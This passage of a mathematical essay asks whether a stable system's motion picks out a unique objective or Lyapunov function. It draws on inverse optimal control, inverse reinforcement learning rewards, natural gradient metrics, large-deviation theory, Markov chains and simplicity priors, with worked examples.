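and fix its overall scale. The cost in this form is then unique unless the problem splits into independent parts. Two carts with separate motors are such a case, since minimising 1 times the first cart's cost plus 5 times the second's leads to the same pushes as minimising their plain sum. With a single push there is nothing to split, so the cost is always unique.

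This is the strongest uniqueness result for Kalman's problem, but it does not supply a Lyapunov function. For the controlled version of the example system, the unique cost is (F + 2y)². The system always uses F = −2y, so its total future cost is zero from every state. All the costs in the family above reduce to this one, because converting them to the standard form removes ax² + 2y², the part that ranked the states. The remaining cost penalizes departures from the control law, much like a reward for doing what the agent was seen to do.

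### The smallest reward that fits

Reward learning has a similar construction. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) consider an agent with an entropy bonus, whose policy is compatible with any choice of state values. From the rewards compatible with the policy, they select the one with the smallest mean square, weighting each state-action pair by its long-run frequency. This reward, which they call the canonical least-squares reward, always exists and is unique when the discount factor is below 1.

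Take again the agent that stays in A 80% of the time and leaves B 80% of the time, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. In the long run it spends 80% of its steps in A, which gives these weights and rewards:

| | Stay in A | Leave A | Stay in B | Leave B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all steps | 64% | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| Logarithm of the policy | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Least-squares reward | 0.29 | −0.47 | −1.16 | −0.40 |

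The average squared reward falls from 0.56 for the logarithm of the policy to 0.17. The reward for staying in B can remain large because that step is rare. Under the new reward, A has a value of 5.14 and B has a value of 4.45.

The construction normalises the potential used in shaping. Belomestny and colleagues say that it selects a representative from the class of compatible rewards and doesn't remove the ambiguity. They chose this average for statistical reasons. With this average, an error in estimating the policy grows by at most a logarithmic factor when they convert the policy into a reward.

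The selected reward depends on how the average weights the four pairs. If all four counted equally, A would be worth 9.51 and B 8.82, but if staying counted more than 19 times as much as leaving, B would be worth more than A. A stable system can be seen as an agent with a single action in every state. For such a system, the construction selects zero reward, because zero reward is compatible with the motion and has the smallest possible average square. Like the unique cost of Jean and Maslovskaya, it gives no ranking when the system has no alternatives.

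### The input behind each construction

Total future squared distance ranks the states of the example system, but the ranking depends on the units used for each coordinate. Suppose someone records y in units half as large, which doubles its values. Squared distance in the new numbers is x² + 4y² in the old ones. The total from (3, 0) is still 4.5, but the total from (0, 1.5) rises from 3.56 to 5.25, so the ranking reverses although the motion is the same. If the running cost (the quantity totaled over time, here squared distance) can be chosen freely, the construction can produce any smooth Lyapunov function.

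A more sophisticated construction would also need such an input. A rule that used only the motion would have to give the same ranking under any labeling of the states. In terms of u = x + 4y and y, the example system is u' = −u and y' = −2y. Multiplying u or y by a nonzero constant relabels the states but leaves both equations unchanged.

Let p be the state with u = 1 and y = 0, and q the state with u = 0 and y = 1. Every Lyapunov function goes to zero at the origin, so shrinking u enough moves p to a state that ranks below q, while q stays fixed. The equations have not changed, so the rule must already have ranked p below q. Shrinking y instead likewise shows that it must have ranked q below p. This is a contradiction, so no such rule exists. The ranking must depend on something other than the motion, such as a unit of measurement, a supply rate, a way of averaging or an assumption about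 what the system would do without its controller.

Defenders can accept this and reply that the input is often not a free choice. If x and y are both positions in metres, doubling one requires doubling the other. If the system keeps a telescope on target and the harm to the picture grows with the squared error, then total future squared distance measures the harm still to come. Inverse optimal control routinely uses such knowledge. *Linear conic optimization for inverse optimal control* (2014) finds that the set of valid costs can be very large and suggests using prior knowledge to reduce it.

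Units alone are not enough to support this reply. Let d be the distance from rest in metres, and let the running cost be d²/(d² + 0.01) instead of d². This cost stays close to 1 until the state is near the origin, so its total is roughly the time the system takes to get there. That time is shorter from (3, 0) than from (0, 1.5), which reverses the ranking by total squared distance. Both running costs depend only on distance, so choosing between them requires appeal to a purpose, and the same motion could serve a different purpose in another machine.

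Willems's theory is the best case for the defenders because physics has supply rates that don't depend on anybody's purpose. But even in physics, one system can have several supply rates. Willems discusses a vessel that exchanges heat with its surroundings. If the supply rate is the flow of heat, the vessel's temperature T is a storage function, in suitable units, and it expresses the conservation of energy. If the supply rate is minus the heat flow divided by the temperature at which the heat arrives, −ln T is a storage function, and it expresses the second law of thermodynamics. (−ln T can be negative, which Willems allows for storage functions in general.) Since −ln T falls as T rises, the two functions rank all of the vessel's states in opposite orders.

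Even when the supply rate is fixed as electrical power, the leaky capacitor's required supply is four times its available storage. All the functions ½pz² rank the voltages alike, so here they differ only in the number of joules they assign. Neither of the two canonical functions gives the energy the capacitor actually holds, which an engineer calculates from the circuit diagram.

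## The view that the mechanism picks the objective

An engineer can work out a capacitor's energy from the circuit diagram because the diagram gives the resistance, which the motion of the charge does not reveal. If a capacitor's charge q leaks away at a rate of q/8 per second, the capacitor could be 1 farad with a leak of 8 ohms or 2 farads with a leak of 4 ohms. The charge follows the same course in both cases, but at 1 coulomb the 1-farad capacitor holds 0.5 joules and the 2-farad one holds 0.25. The resistance distinguishes them because the slope of the energy with respect to charge is the voltage, which equals resistance times current. That slope is q with the 8-ohm leak and q/2 with the 4-ohm one.

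The view that the mechanism picks the objective extends this reasoning to stable systems in general. Once we know how strongly a system's parts resist its motion in each direction, at most one function can be the one it descends. Without that knowledge, every strict Lyapunov function qualifies as "the function that the system descends", so the phrase doesn't identify a particular function.

### Steepest descent on any Lyapunov function

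The steepest way down is the one that loses the most height per unit of distance, so it depends on how we measure distance. A metric assigns to each state z a symmetric positive definite matrix G, and a small step s from z then has squared length sᵀGs. A system z' = f(z) follows the steepest descent of V under this metric if

Gf = −∇V

A small step s lowers V by −∇V·s = fᵀGs. When lengths are measured with G, this is at most the length of f times the length of s, with equality only if s points along f. If G is the identity matrix, this is ordinary gradient descent.

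Now suppose that we know f and a strict Lyapunov function V, and want a G that fits. Write w for −∇V. Because V falls along the motion, w·f is positive away from rest. Choose any positive number α and set

G = wwᵀ/(w·f) + α(I − ffᵀ/(f·f))

The second term ignores the part of a step that lies along f, so it sends f to zero. The first term sends f to w. Together they give Gf = w, as required. G is also positive definite, because

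sᵀGs = (w·s)²/(w·f) + α · (squared length of the part of s at right angles to f)

could only be zero if s pointed along f and w·s were zero, which w·f > 0 rules out. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová (2012), in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*, proved this for any continuous rule, on curved spaces as well as flat ones. The metric covers every state except the equilibria, where f is zero and the formula breaks down.

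In the example system, x' = −x + 4y and y' = −2y, the velocity at (0, 1) is (4, −2), whereas ordinary steepest descent on V = x² + 4y² would go straight down the y axis. With α = 5, the formula gives a G with rows (1, 2) and (2, 8), so a small step (a, b) has squared length a² + 4ab + 8b². Measured this way, V falls at a rate of 2.83 per unit of length in the direction (0, −1) and 4 in the direction (2, −1), which the system takes.

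If we replace x² + 4y² with x² + ky², the only change to G at this state is that the 8 becomes 4 + k, which is 7 for k = 3 and 14 for k = 10. These two functions rank (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) in opposite orders, but the metric changes to offset any change we make to the function.

### Learning as steepest descent

Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, apply the same construction to learning. Their system is a list of adjustable numbers, such as the connection strengths in a brain or an artificial neural network, and V is the loss, a score of how badly the system performs a task. They call a learning rule effective if the loss is lower after some fixed stretch of time m than before it. The loss may rise in between. Its average over a window of length m still falls steadily, because that average changes at the rate

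[loss at t + m − loss at t] / m

which is negative. They can therefore treat the loss as always falling, and conclude that the rule is natural gradient descent, the name in machine learning for steepest descent under a metric other than the ordinary one. The argument also covers rules that move in separate steps, if the loss is smooth and the steps are small enough.

They add that the form of G above is essentially the only one, since any valid metric consists of the first term plus a term that sends f to zero and is positive in all other directions. This leaves one free number, α, at each state in the plane and 45 at each state with ten variables, so knowing V does not determine the metric.

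One of their tests uses feedback alignment, a proposal for how brains might learn, which trains a network by sending errors backwards through fixed random connections instead of the network's own, as the standard method does. When they trained a network this way to recognise handwritten digits, its loss sometimes rose from one step to the next but fell on average, and they computed a metric for its updates. Their other test uses a stable linear system, with the squared distance from equilibrium, totalled over the future, as its loss. Replacing squared distance with another running cost would have given a different loss and metric for the same motion.

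Shoji and colleagues take the result to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. They may be right, but the result makes it harder to say which function's gradient the learning follows. A network that improves at a task descends the loss for that task, and in the same sense it descends any other function that decreases as it learns.

They also find the metric that treats directions as evenly as possible, meaning the one with the smallest condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. It uses α = (w·w)/(w·f), and its condition number is

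(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|)

where ψ is the angle between the motion and the ordinary downhill direction. The ratio is 1 if the two coincide and grows without limit as they approach a right angle. It is tempting to compare candidate functions this way and choose the one that needs the least distorted metric. At (0, 1), the ratio is 17.9 for x² + 4y² and 66 for ½(x + 4y)² + y², which favours x² + 4y². But if we describe the same system by u = x + 4y and y, the ratios are 17.9 and 1, because in those coordinates the system is ordinary gradient descent on ½u² + y². The comparison depends on the coordinates, so it can't settle the matter.

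### One metric, at most one function

Fixing the metric G first removes the ambiguity in V. The equation Gf = −∇V then gives the gradient of V at every state, which determines V up to an added constant.

A small bead creeps along a line through thick liquid, with position z and z' = −z. The force needed to move it is its speed times the thickness of the liquid, which plays the role of the metric, and this force equals the downward slope of the bead's energy. If the thickness is 1 everywhere, the energy is z²/2, and the positions 1 and −1 are equally high. If the liquid is three times as thick to the right of zero, the energy is 1.5 at position 1 and 0.5 at position −1. The bead moves the same way in both cases, but in the second it heats the liquid three times as much starting from 1 as it does starting from −1. A defender of the view would say that −1 really is the lower state in the second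 case, and that an observer who only filmed the bead would miss a measurable fact about it.

Some metrics yield no function at all, because −Gf has to be the gradient of something. The example system has already failed this test under the ordinary metric. Among metrics that are the same at every state, those that pass have rows (g, 4g) and (4g, h) with h greater than 16g, and they give

V = (g/2)(x + 4y)² + (h − 16g)y²

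Under all of these functions, (1, 1) is worse than (1, −1), and (0, 1.5) is worse than (3, 0). None of them has the form x² + ky².

Those functions need a metric that varies from state to state, and that metric does not continue smoothly through the equilibrium. Brooks and Maas (2022), in *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional*, worked out when a metric can do so. V must decrease along every orbit, and HA must be symmetric, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of V at the equilibrium and A is the matrix of the linearised motion there. For quadratic functions in the example system, this symmetry condition leaves exactly the family above. A function with higher-order terms can still differ from that family far from the equilibrium, but its quadratic part must belong to it.

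This condition seems reasonable for a physical metric, since nothing should make a liquid's thickness change abruptly at the one place where the bead stops. If we accept it and consider only quadratic functions, we can rank (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) without measuring any part of the mechanism. We still can't rank (1, 0) and (−4, 1), whose values are g/2 and h − 16g. These are the states with u = 1, y = 0 and with u = 0, y = 1, and no rule that uses only the motion can rank them.

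Many systems have no such metric. If we plot the angle of a lightly damped pendulum against its speed, the orbit spirals in towards rest. Bárta, in his later paper on evolution equations, proves that if orbits spiral this way, no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function has a metric that extends to the resting point. The pendulum's energy also isn't a strict Lyapunov function, because it stops falling for an instant at the end of each swing, when the speed and therefore the friction are zero, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

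That is awkward, because energy is the first function anyone would name after looking at the pendulum's mechanism. *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, by McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, uses a more general form, in which the motion is a matrix times ∇V and the matrix need not be symmetric. For a particle with friction, the antisymmetric part of the matrix exchanges kinetic and potential energy without loss, and the symmetric part is friction. In the example system, the formula splits the velocity (4, −2) at (0, 1) into (0, −2), which is ordinary descent on x² + 4y² at a quarter of the usual speed, and (4, 0), a sideways motion that leaves x² + 4y² unchanged. An observer of the motion alone could equally well attribute the sideways part to a skewed metric, and only the mechanism can show which account is right.

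### What improbable motion reveals

Real systems also jitter, and the jitter contains information about the mechanism that the average motion lacks. Suppose that the noise is weak. The system then nearly always follows its usual orbit, and the probability that it follows some other path instead is roughly

e^(−n · cost of the path)

where n is large when the noise is weak. (In a gas or a crowd, n is the number of particles or people.) Large-deviation theory is the study of such probabilities. The cost of a path is the integral over time of a function L(z, s), where s is the velocity at which the system passes through z. L is zero if s is the usual velocity f(z) and positive otherwise.

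Mielke, Peletier and Renger (2013), in *On the relation between gradient flows and the large-deviation principle*, asked when L singles out a function that drives the motion. They look for a function S of the state and a dissipation Ψ such that

L(z, s) = Ψ(z, s) + Ψ*(z, −∇S) + ∇S·s

Ψ(s) is the dissipation potential, which measures resistance to moving at velocity s. Its convex dual, Ψ*, is the corresponding function of force, evaluated here at −∇S. In ordinary steepest descent, Ψ(s) = ½sᵀGs and Ψ*(ξ) = ½ξᵀG⁻¹ξ.

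If they require only that S and Ψ reproduce the usual motion, any function can serve as S. More surprisingly, this is still so if the right-hand side has to equal L at every velocity, and so to reproduce the probability of every fluctuation. What changes the result is a condition on the prices. Standing still must be the cheapest velocity for Ψ, and zero the cheapest force for Ψ*. Ψ is then flat at s = 0, so differentiating the equation there leaves

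∇S(z) = slope of L(z, s) in s, at s = 0

The right-hand side comes entirely from the fluctuations. Mielke and colleagues' integrability condition requires these slopes to be the gradient of some function. If the condition holds, S is that function, unique up to a constant, and Ψ is also unique. Otherwise, no driving function exists.

This is the strongest form of the claim that a mechanism determines its objective, because it specifies exactly when this happens and leaves the observer nothing to choose afterwards. But it depends on a prior decision about what counts as driving. Mielke and colleagues explain that they adopted the condition on the dissipation potentials because it makes S a Lyapunov function and ensures that the motion stops wherever S is stationary. Both requirements are sensible, but the data don't impose them.

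### One motion, two kinds of noise

Let the example system receive small random kicks whose covariance is (2/n)K per unit of time, for some matrix K. Then

L(z, s) = ¼(s − f)ᵀK⁻¹(s − f)

and its slope at s = 0 is −½K⁻¹f. The inverse of the noise covariance therefore acts as the metric, apart from the factor ½. The system resists moving in directions in which the noise rarely pushes it.

The quasipotential of a state is the cost of the cheapest path to it from rest. States with a high quasipotential are ones that the noise hardly ever produces. For a linear system z' = Az, one solves

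AΣ + ΣAᵀ = −2K

for Σ, and the quasipotential is ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z. It falls along every noiseless orbit, so it is a Lyapunov function.

Suppose first that x and y receive independent kicks of equal strength, so that K is the identity matrix. The solution Σ has rows (11/3, 2/3) and (2/3, 1/2), and the quasipotential is

(0.36x² − 0.96xy + 2.64y²)/2

This is 1.98 at (1, −1) and 1.02 at (1, 1), so (1, −1) is the worse state by this measure. A kick that raises y also makes x increase, which helps noise move the system to (1, 1). The same effect opposes movement to (1, −1). Total future squared distance gave the opposite ranking.

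Now let K have rows (20, −4) and (−4, 1), so that kicks that raise y tend to lower x. These numbers look odd, but in terms of u = x + 4y and y they describe independent kicks with strengths 4 and 1. Since u and y also move independently, the system separates into two one-variable systems. The quasipotential is u²/8 + y², or

(0.25x² + 2xy + 6y²)/2

It is 2.125 at (1, −1) and 4.125 at (1, 1), so the ranking reverses. Without the noise, the two systems would move identically from every starting state.

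The two cases also differ in whether a driving function exists. With equal kicks, the slopes of L at s = 0 are ½x − 2y in the x direction and y in the y direction. The mixed derivatives are −2 and 0. Because they are unequal, the integrability condition fails and no driving function exists. With the correlated kicks, the condition holds, and the driving function S is half the quasipotential.

The failure affects how the noise pushes the system away from rest. With the correlated kicks, the most likely path up to a state is the path down in reverse, but with equal kicks it is a different path. The system descends through (0, 1) with velocity (4, −2), so the reverse path would have velocity (−4, 2) there. With equal kicks, the most likely velocity on the way up is instead (3.04, 3.28), so the system moves to the right both on the way down and on the way up.

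A defender of the view can respond to the failure by accepting that a system with equal kicks has no objective, or by keeping the quasipotential Φ and relaxing the condition. With equal kicks, the velocity at every state is −∇Φ plus a circulating part at right angles to ∇Φ, which doesn't change Φ. Mielke and colleagues mention a formula for particles with inertia that sets such a circulating part aside before applying the decomposition, and the example system fits it, with half of Φ as S. They left open what form to expect in general.

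Relaxing the condition makes the view much less selective. Each quadratic Lyapunov function of the example system is the quasipotential for exactly one K, which we can find by working backwards from the function. For x² + 4y², K is proportional to the matrix with rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1). The noise now plays the role of the running cost, and each choice of one corresponds to a choice of the other. The integrability condition, by contrast, holds only if the noise in u is independent of the noise in y, which gives the family (g/2)(x + 4y)² + (h − 16g)y² again.

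Noise is also evidence about the mechanism only if the mechanism produces it. If the device sits on a table that starts to vibrate from side to side, its quasipotential changes although nobody has touched the device, and it would be strange to say that its objective had changed. Heat is different, because the same molecular collisions that jostle the bead in the liquid also slow it down. Where the liquid is three times as viscous, the noise is a third as strong, and the calculation gives back the bead's energy divided by the temperature.

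### Crowds and detailed balance

When a crowd wanders between rooms, the noise is certainly part of the mechanism. The share of the crowd in each room changes smoothly only because many people are moving at random, and in a finite crowd some of that randomness remains as fluctuations in the shares.

A Markov chain satisfies detailed balance if, at equilibrium, as many people go from room i to room j as from j to i, for every pair of rooms. A film of the crowd at equilibrium would then look the same forwards and backwards. Mielke and colleagues prove that under detailed balance the integrability condition holds, and that the driving function is half the relative entropy. Conversely, if L has the matching symmetry between forward and backward velocities, the chain satisfies detailed balance. (Their closing discussion makes detailed balance equivalent to having any driving function at all, which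 is more than this theorem establishes.)

Their counterexample amounts to three rooms with one-way doors, from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 1, which everyone passes through at rate 1. The equilibrium is one third in each room, but people keep going round. With shares p₁, p₂ and p₃, the slopes of L at zero velocity are

⅓ (ln(p₁/p₃), ln(p₂/p₁), ln(p₃/p₂))

and no function has these as its gradient. Relative entropy still falls, as does every other f-divergence, so this crowd has plenty of Lyapunov functions and no driving function.

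Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, reached a similar boundary without using fluctuations. He found that the shares follow the steepest descent of relative entropy, under a metric that is smooth through equilibrium, exactly when the chain satisfies detailed balance. If any smooth function can take the place of relative entropy, the requirement weakens to a matrix of rates that must have only real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors. This still excludes chains that oscillate on their way to equilibrium, such as the one with one-way doors.

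Dietert also asked which functions work for all the detailed-balance chains with a given equilibrium. Their second derivatives at equilibrium must match those of relative entropy, up to a constant factor. This condition determines the function near equilibrium but not further away, and chi-squared also satisfies it. Requiring a smooth metric therefore isn't enough to choose between relative entropy and chi-squared, the two functions that ranked distributions of the crowd in opposite orders.

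Fluctuations can select one objective when several fit the same equation. *On microscopic origins of generalized gradient structures* (Liero, Mielke and colleagues, 2018) gives the equation p' = 1 − 2p for the share p of a crowd in one of two rooms. This equation is steepest descent on (p − ½)² with a constant metric. It is also a descent on the entropy p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p) if the speed can depend on the force through a hyperbolic sine instead of proportionally. Large deviations, which describe the probabilities of rare fluctuations, select the entropy as the objective.

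With equal rates, squared distance and relative entropy both rank the shares by their distance from ½, so the choice between them affects only the scale. With uneven rates, the choice also affects the ranking. If people leave room 1 at rate 4 and enter it at rate 1, then p' = 1 − 5p, and the equilibrium is 0.2. The squared distance is the same at p = 0 and p = 0.4, but relative entropy is 0.22 at 0 and 0.10 at 0.4. The higher value at 0 reflects its lower probability. In a crowd of a hundred people at equilibrium, the chance of finding room 1 empty is about 1 in 5 billion, and the chance of finding exactly forty people there is about 1 in 400,000.

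A separate argument leads to the same choice. If the metric belongs to the mechanism and the function to the forces acting on it, then changing the forces, for instance by making one of the rooms more attractive, should not change the metric. *Cosh gradient systems and tilting* (2022) calls such a change a tilt of the energy, and finds that in one of its Markov examples only the hyperbolic structure keeps the same dissipation under every tilt. The paper warns that modifying a structure to pass this test gives no information about where the structure came from.

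### Objectives that a system stores

Some systems contain a description of what they are to minimise, so their memory is the natural mechanism to examine. But a formula in memory may have no effect. Flint's square-root program, for example, calculates the value of (z² − 2)² and never uses it. If somebody changed that formula to (z² − 3)², the program would still find √2. If they instead changed the 2 to a 3 in the line that calculates the slope, the program would find √3.

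The causal test for a stored objective is to edit the stored quantity, predict how a system pursuing the edited objective would behave, and check whether the system behaves that way. This test can distinguish systems whose motion is identical. Here are three possible controllers for the version of the example system in which a controller chooses the push F = y'. The last two store a running cost and calculate the push with the lowest total cost.

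| What the controller stores | Push | Total cost from (3, 0) | Total cost from (0, 1) | Push after somebody erases the xy term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The number 2 | −2y | None | None | There is no such term |
| x² − 4xy + 4y² + F² | −2y | 4.5 | 2 | −0.43x − 2.73y |
| ¼x² − xy + 4y² + F² | −2y | 1.125 | 2 | −0.14x − 2.26y |

All three produce the example system exactly. The two stored costs rank (3, 0) and (0, 1) in opposite orders, and erasing one term makes the controllers behave differently. The tester has to remove or replace an existing term to expose this difference. If the tester instead adds x² to both stored costs, both controllers switch to −0.43x − 2.73y. The two costs differ by the rate of change of ⅜x², which is the continuous version of potential shaping, so adding the same term to both leaves them equivalent.

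One objection is that most stable systems don't store an objective. The controller that holds the number 2 has a rule for responding but no objective, and the bead has no memory at all. Training does not guarantee a stored objective either. While feedback alignment trains a network to read digits, the training program holds the correct labels, and changing them changes what the network learns. The finished network no longer receives any labels. It may have built something that works like an objective internally, or it may only have learned many useful responses to its inputs, and the fall in loss during training doesn't show which.

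A defender of this view can accept all this. Not every stable system has to have an objective of this sort, and a test that some systems fail is more informative than a theorem that holds for all of them. The bead still has an energy, which the thickness of the liquid determines. But if that energy counts as an objective, the word covers two different things. The bead's energy explains its motion by way of forces and friction, whereas a stored cost explains a controller's pushes by way of a calculation. A device can have both, and one can fall while the other rises. For example, a motor that lifts a weight to a stored target height reduces its stored cost, the error in height, while increasing the weight's energy.

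It is also hard to say what a memory contains. The table labels its entries as costs, but a real memory holds only numbers. A controller that stored the negative of each cost and looked for the highest total would push in the same way. That ambiguity is harmless because both interpretations rank the states identically, but other planner-reward pairs can rank them differently. Someone could claim that the third controller really stores x² − 4xy + 4y² + F², in a code that leaves out ¾x² − 3xy. Under that code, erasing the xy term from memory does not erase it from the objective, so the controller's new push is no longer evidence against the claim.

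The best reply is that the investigator has to fix the code before making the edit. A push of −0.14x − 2.26y is then a definite prediction, and a reading that gets many such predictions right is unlikely to have done so by luck. This rules out codes invented afterwards to fit the result, but not the code that subtracts ¾x² − 3xy, which someone could announce in advance and which would predict every edit correctly. The objection to that code is that it is needlessly complicated, so anyone who reads an objective out of a memory is already relying on a preference for simple descriptions.

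## The view that the simplest function is the objective

Anyone who trusts simple descriptions that far can apply the same preference directly to Lyapunov functions, even when the system has no memory to read. They would choose the function with the shortest description among all those that fit the motion. This is Occam's razor, which has worked well elsewhere. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of measurements, and scientists who draw a simple one tend to predict the next measurement better than those who draw a complicated one.

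### Measuring simplicity

For the example system, x' = −x + 4y and y' = −2y, the shortest candidate is squared distance, x² + y², but it rises along part of the orbit from (0, 1). Using other even powers doesn't help, because on the line x = 2y the function xᵃ + yᵇ changes at the rate a(2y)ᵃ − 2byᵇ, which is positive for some y whatever a and b are. So the function needs a coefficient. The family x² + ky² works for every k above 2, and the smallest whole number above 2 is 3. Under x² + 3y², (1, 1) and (1, −1) are equally good, and (3, 0) is worse than (0, 1.5).

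The usual measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. A million nines in a row have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity because no program much shorter than the digits themselves outputs them. No algorithm can calculate the complexity of every object, so in practice people compare the shortest descriptions they have found.

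A simplicity prior turns these lengths into probabilities by giving a program of ℓ bits the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each bit saved doubles the weight. In the example, this prior can favor a different ranking from the simplest function's. Suppose the candidates are x² + ky² for whole numbers k, and differ in length only by the bits needed to write k. Elias's gamma code, a common code for whole numbers, takes 3 bits for the number 3, 5 bits for each number from 4 to 7, 7 bits for each from 8 to 15, and so on. Among the values that work, k = 3 then has a probability of 1/3, k = 4 has 1/12, and all the larger numbers together have 7/12. Although the most probable function makes (3, 0) the worse state, (3, 0) is more likely to be the better one, because many slightly longer functions rank it that way.

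Complexity also depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, recall that the complexities in any two languages differ by at most a constant, the length of a translator between them, but that this constant can be arbitrarily large. A short translator hardly matters for long objects, but it does matter for a Lyapunov function of six symbols. In the coordinates u = x + 4y and y, which shrink independently of each other, the shortest Lyapunov function is u² + y². It is 9 at (x, y) = (3, 0) and 38.25 at (0, 1.5), which reverses the ranking given by x² + 3y². The function x² + 3y² is the shorter of the two in x and y, where u² + y² becomes (x + 4y)² + y², but the longer in u and y, where it becomes (u − 4y)² + 3y².

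### A recipe that always works

For every stable system, we can write down a Lyapunov function that is hardly longer than the equations of motion. This is a problem for defenders of the view, who may hope that we learn something about a system by finding a short Lyapunov function for it, as we learn something about a set of measurements by finding a short law that fits them.

Let f be the rule of motion and K(f) its complexity. Take a fixed program that follows the orbit from a given state and adds up the squared distance from rest over the whole future. Attached to any program for f, it computes a function V, so

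K(V) ≤ K(f) + c

where c is the length of the fixed program and is the same for every system. If orbits converge exponentially fast, V is a Lyapunov function. For slower systems such as x' = −x³, where the total is infinite, a different recipe works. Let m(t) be the greatest distance from rest that the orbit reaches at time t or later, and define

V = ∫₀^∞ e^(−t) m(t) dt

Because m never rises and shrinks to zero, starting further along the orbit always gives a smaller integral. The result may have kinks, but it falls along every orbit of every stable system. (For x' = −x it is |x|/2.)

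So if the rule of motion takes a thousand pages to write down, the system has a Lyapunov function that takes a thousand pages and a paragraph. Knowing that this function exists therefore adds nothing to knowing that the system is stable. The extra paragraph, which is the recipe for building the function, also involves a choice, since replacing squared distance d² with d²/(d² + 0.01) adds only a few symbols but reverses the order of (3, 0) and (0, 1.5) in the example.

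### Counting the metric as well

A Lyapunov function can also be short because it leaves out most of the system. Consider

x' = −x + h(x, y)·y
y' = −y − h(x, y)·x

where h is any smooth function. The terms with h cancel in the chain rule, so x² + y² falls at the rate 2(x² + y²) whatever h is. Somebody could code a whole encyclopaedia into h as a pattern of eddies, and x² + y² would still be a perfectly good Lyapunov function containing none of it.

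A description can compete with the equations only if it reproduces the motion. V does this together with a metric G, through the steepest descent equation f = −G⁻¹∇V, so a fair count must include both. Any pair (G, V) that fits gives f by this short calculation, so K(f) is at most K(G, V) plus a constant. Conversely, if orbits converge exponentially, the recipe computes V from f, and the formula of Bárta, Chill and Fašangová then computes G from f and V. The lowest possible K(G, V) is therefore K(f), the complexity of the equations, up to a constant. Many pairs reach it, because other short recipes for V do equally well.

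In the example, counting the metric's complexity along with the function's changes which function is simplest. The function ½(x + 4y)² + y² needs only the constant metric with rows (1, 4) and (4, 17), whereas x² + 3y² needs a metric that varies from state to state. The pair with the constant metric is much shorter when written out. Its function is 4.5 at (3, 0) and 20.25 at (0, 1.5), so it ranks these states in the opposite order from x² + 3y². But if the matrix that multiplies ∇V need not be symmetric, x² + 3y² also has a constant matrix, with rows (−½, ⅔) and (0, −⅓), and could again be the simplest choice. The two equations of motion, without an objective, are shorter than any of these pairs.

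### Simple systems without polynomial Lyapunov functions

Engineers usually look for a Lyapunov function among polynomials and measure simplicity by degree, preferring a low one. This measure doesn't involve programs or translators. Every stable linear system has a Lyapunov function of degree two, but some very simple stable nonlinear systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree.

Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo published the best-known example in *A globally asymptotically stable polynomial vector field with no polynomial Lyapunov function* (2011):

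x' = −x + xy
y' = −y

*Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) describes it as arguably "the next simplest system" after the linear ones. Every orbit converges to the origin, because log(1 + x²) + y² always falls. Ahmadi's doctoral thesis, *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012), rules out polynomials by comparing a candidate's values at two points. *On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (2018) gives the solution explicitly:

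x(t) = x₀e^(−t) · e^(y₀(1 − e^(−t)))
y(t) = y₀e^(−t)

If the system starts at (k, k), it reaches (e^(k−1), 1) after a time of ln k. From (10, 10), it reaches (8,103, 1) before turning back towards the origin. As k grows, a polynomial's value at the starting point grows like a power of k, but its value at the later point grows exponentially, so for large enough k the polynomial must have risen. (If the polynomial does not depend on x when y = 1, the same argument works at another value of y.) By contrast, log(1 + x²) + y² falls from 104.6 to 19.0 on the path from (10, 10), because the logarithm grows so slowly. The same 2018 paper proves that no ratio of polynomials is a Lyapunov function for this system either.

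This failure occurs far from rest. Peet proved that any polynomial system that converges exponentially near its resting state, as this one does, has a polynomial Lyapunov function on bounded regions. In other systems, the failure occurs arbitrarily close to rest. *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* (2018) constructs a polynomial system of degree seven that has no analytic Lyapunov function (one that equals its own power series) on any neighbourhood of the origin.

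That left homogeneous systems, in which doubling the state multiplies every velocity by the same fixed power of two. Ahmadi conjectured that these always have a polynomial Lyapunov function if they are stable. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in two variables, and the proof checker Lean accepted a formal version of the proof. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, the system is

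r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ)
θ' = r²

The state circles the origin, and in every half-turn its distance from the origin first grows about 34-fold and then shrinks about 790-fold. A Lyapunov function has to decrease the whole time, so it must take very different values at states that are equally far from the origin but in different directions.

Polynomials can't vary that sharply with direction. Let p(θ) be a candidate of degree 2N on the unit circle, and let g = p'/(2Np) be its relative slope per unit of degree. For the candidate never to rise, g must satisfy g ≤ 1 − 5 cos 2θ for every θ. Liu and Fitzsimmons compare the Fourier coefficients of this inequality's terms at two cycles per turn. The coefficient of 5 cos 2θ has size 5/2. The coefficient of g is smaller than 1 for a positive polynomial of any degree, and the coefficient of the gap between the two sides is at most 1, because the gap is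 never negative and averages 1. The coefficients of g and the gap would have to add up to a size of 5/2, but their sum is smaller than 2.

The system still has Lyapunov functions with short formulas. Liu and Fitzsimmons give two:

H = (x² + y²) · e^(−10xy/(x² + y²))
R = (x² + y²) · [(x² − xy + y²)/(x² + xy + y²)]⁵

At (20, 0) both functions equal 400. At (1, −1), H is 297 and R is 486, so they rank the two states in opposite orders. H is simpler in a language with a built-in exponential, and R is simpler in one with only arithmetic.

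### Planners and rewards

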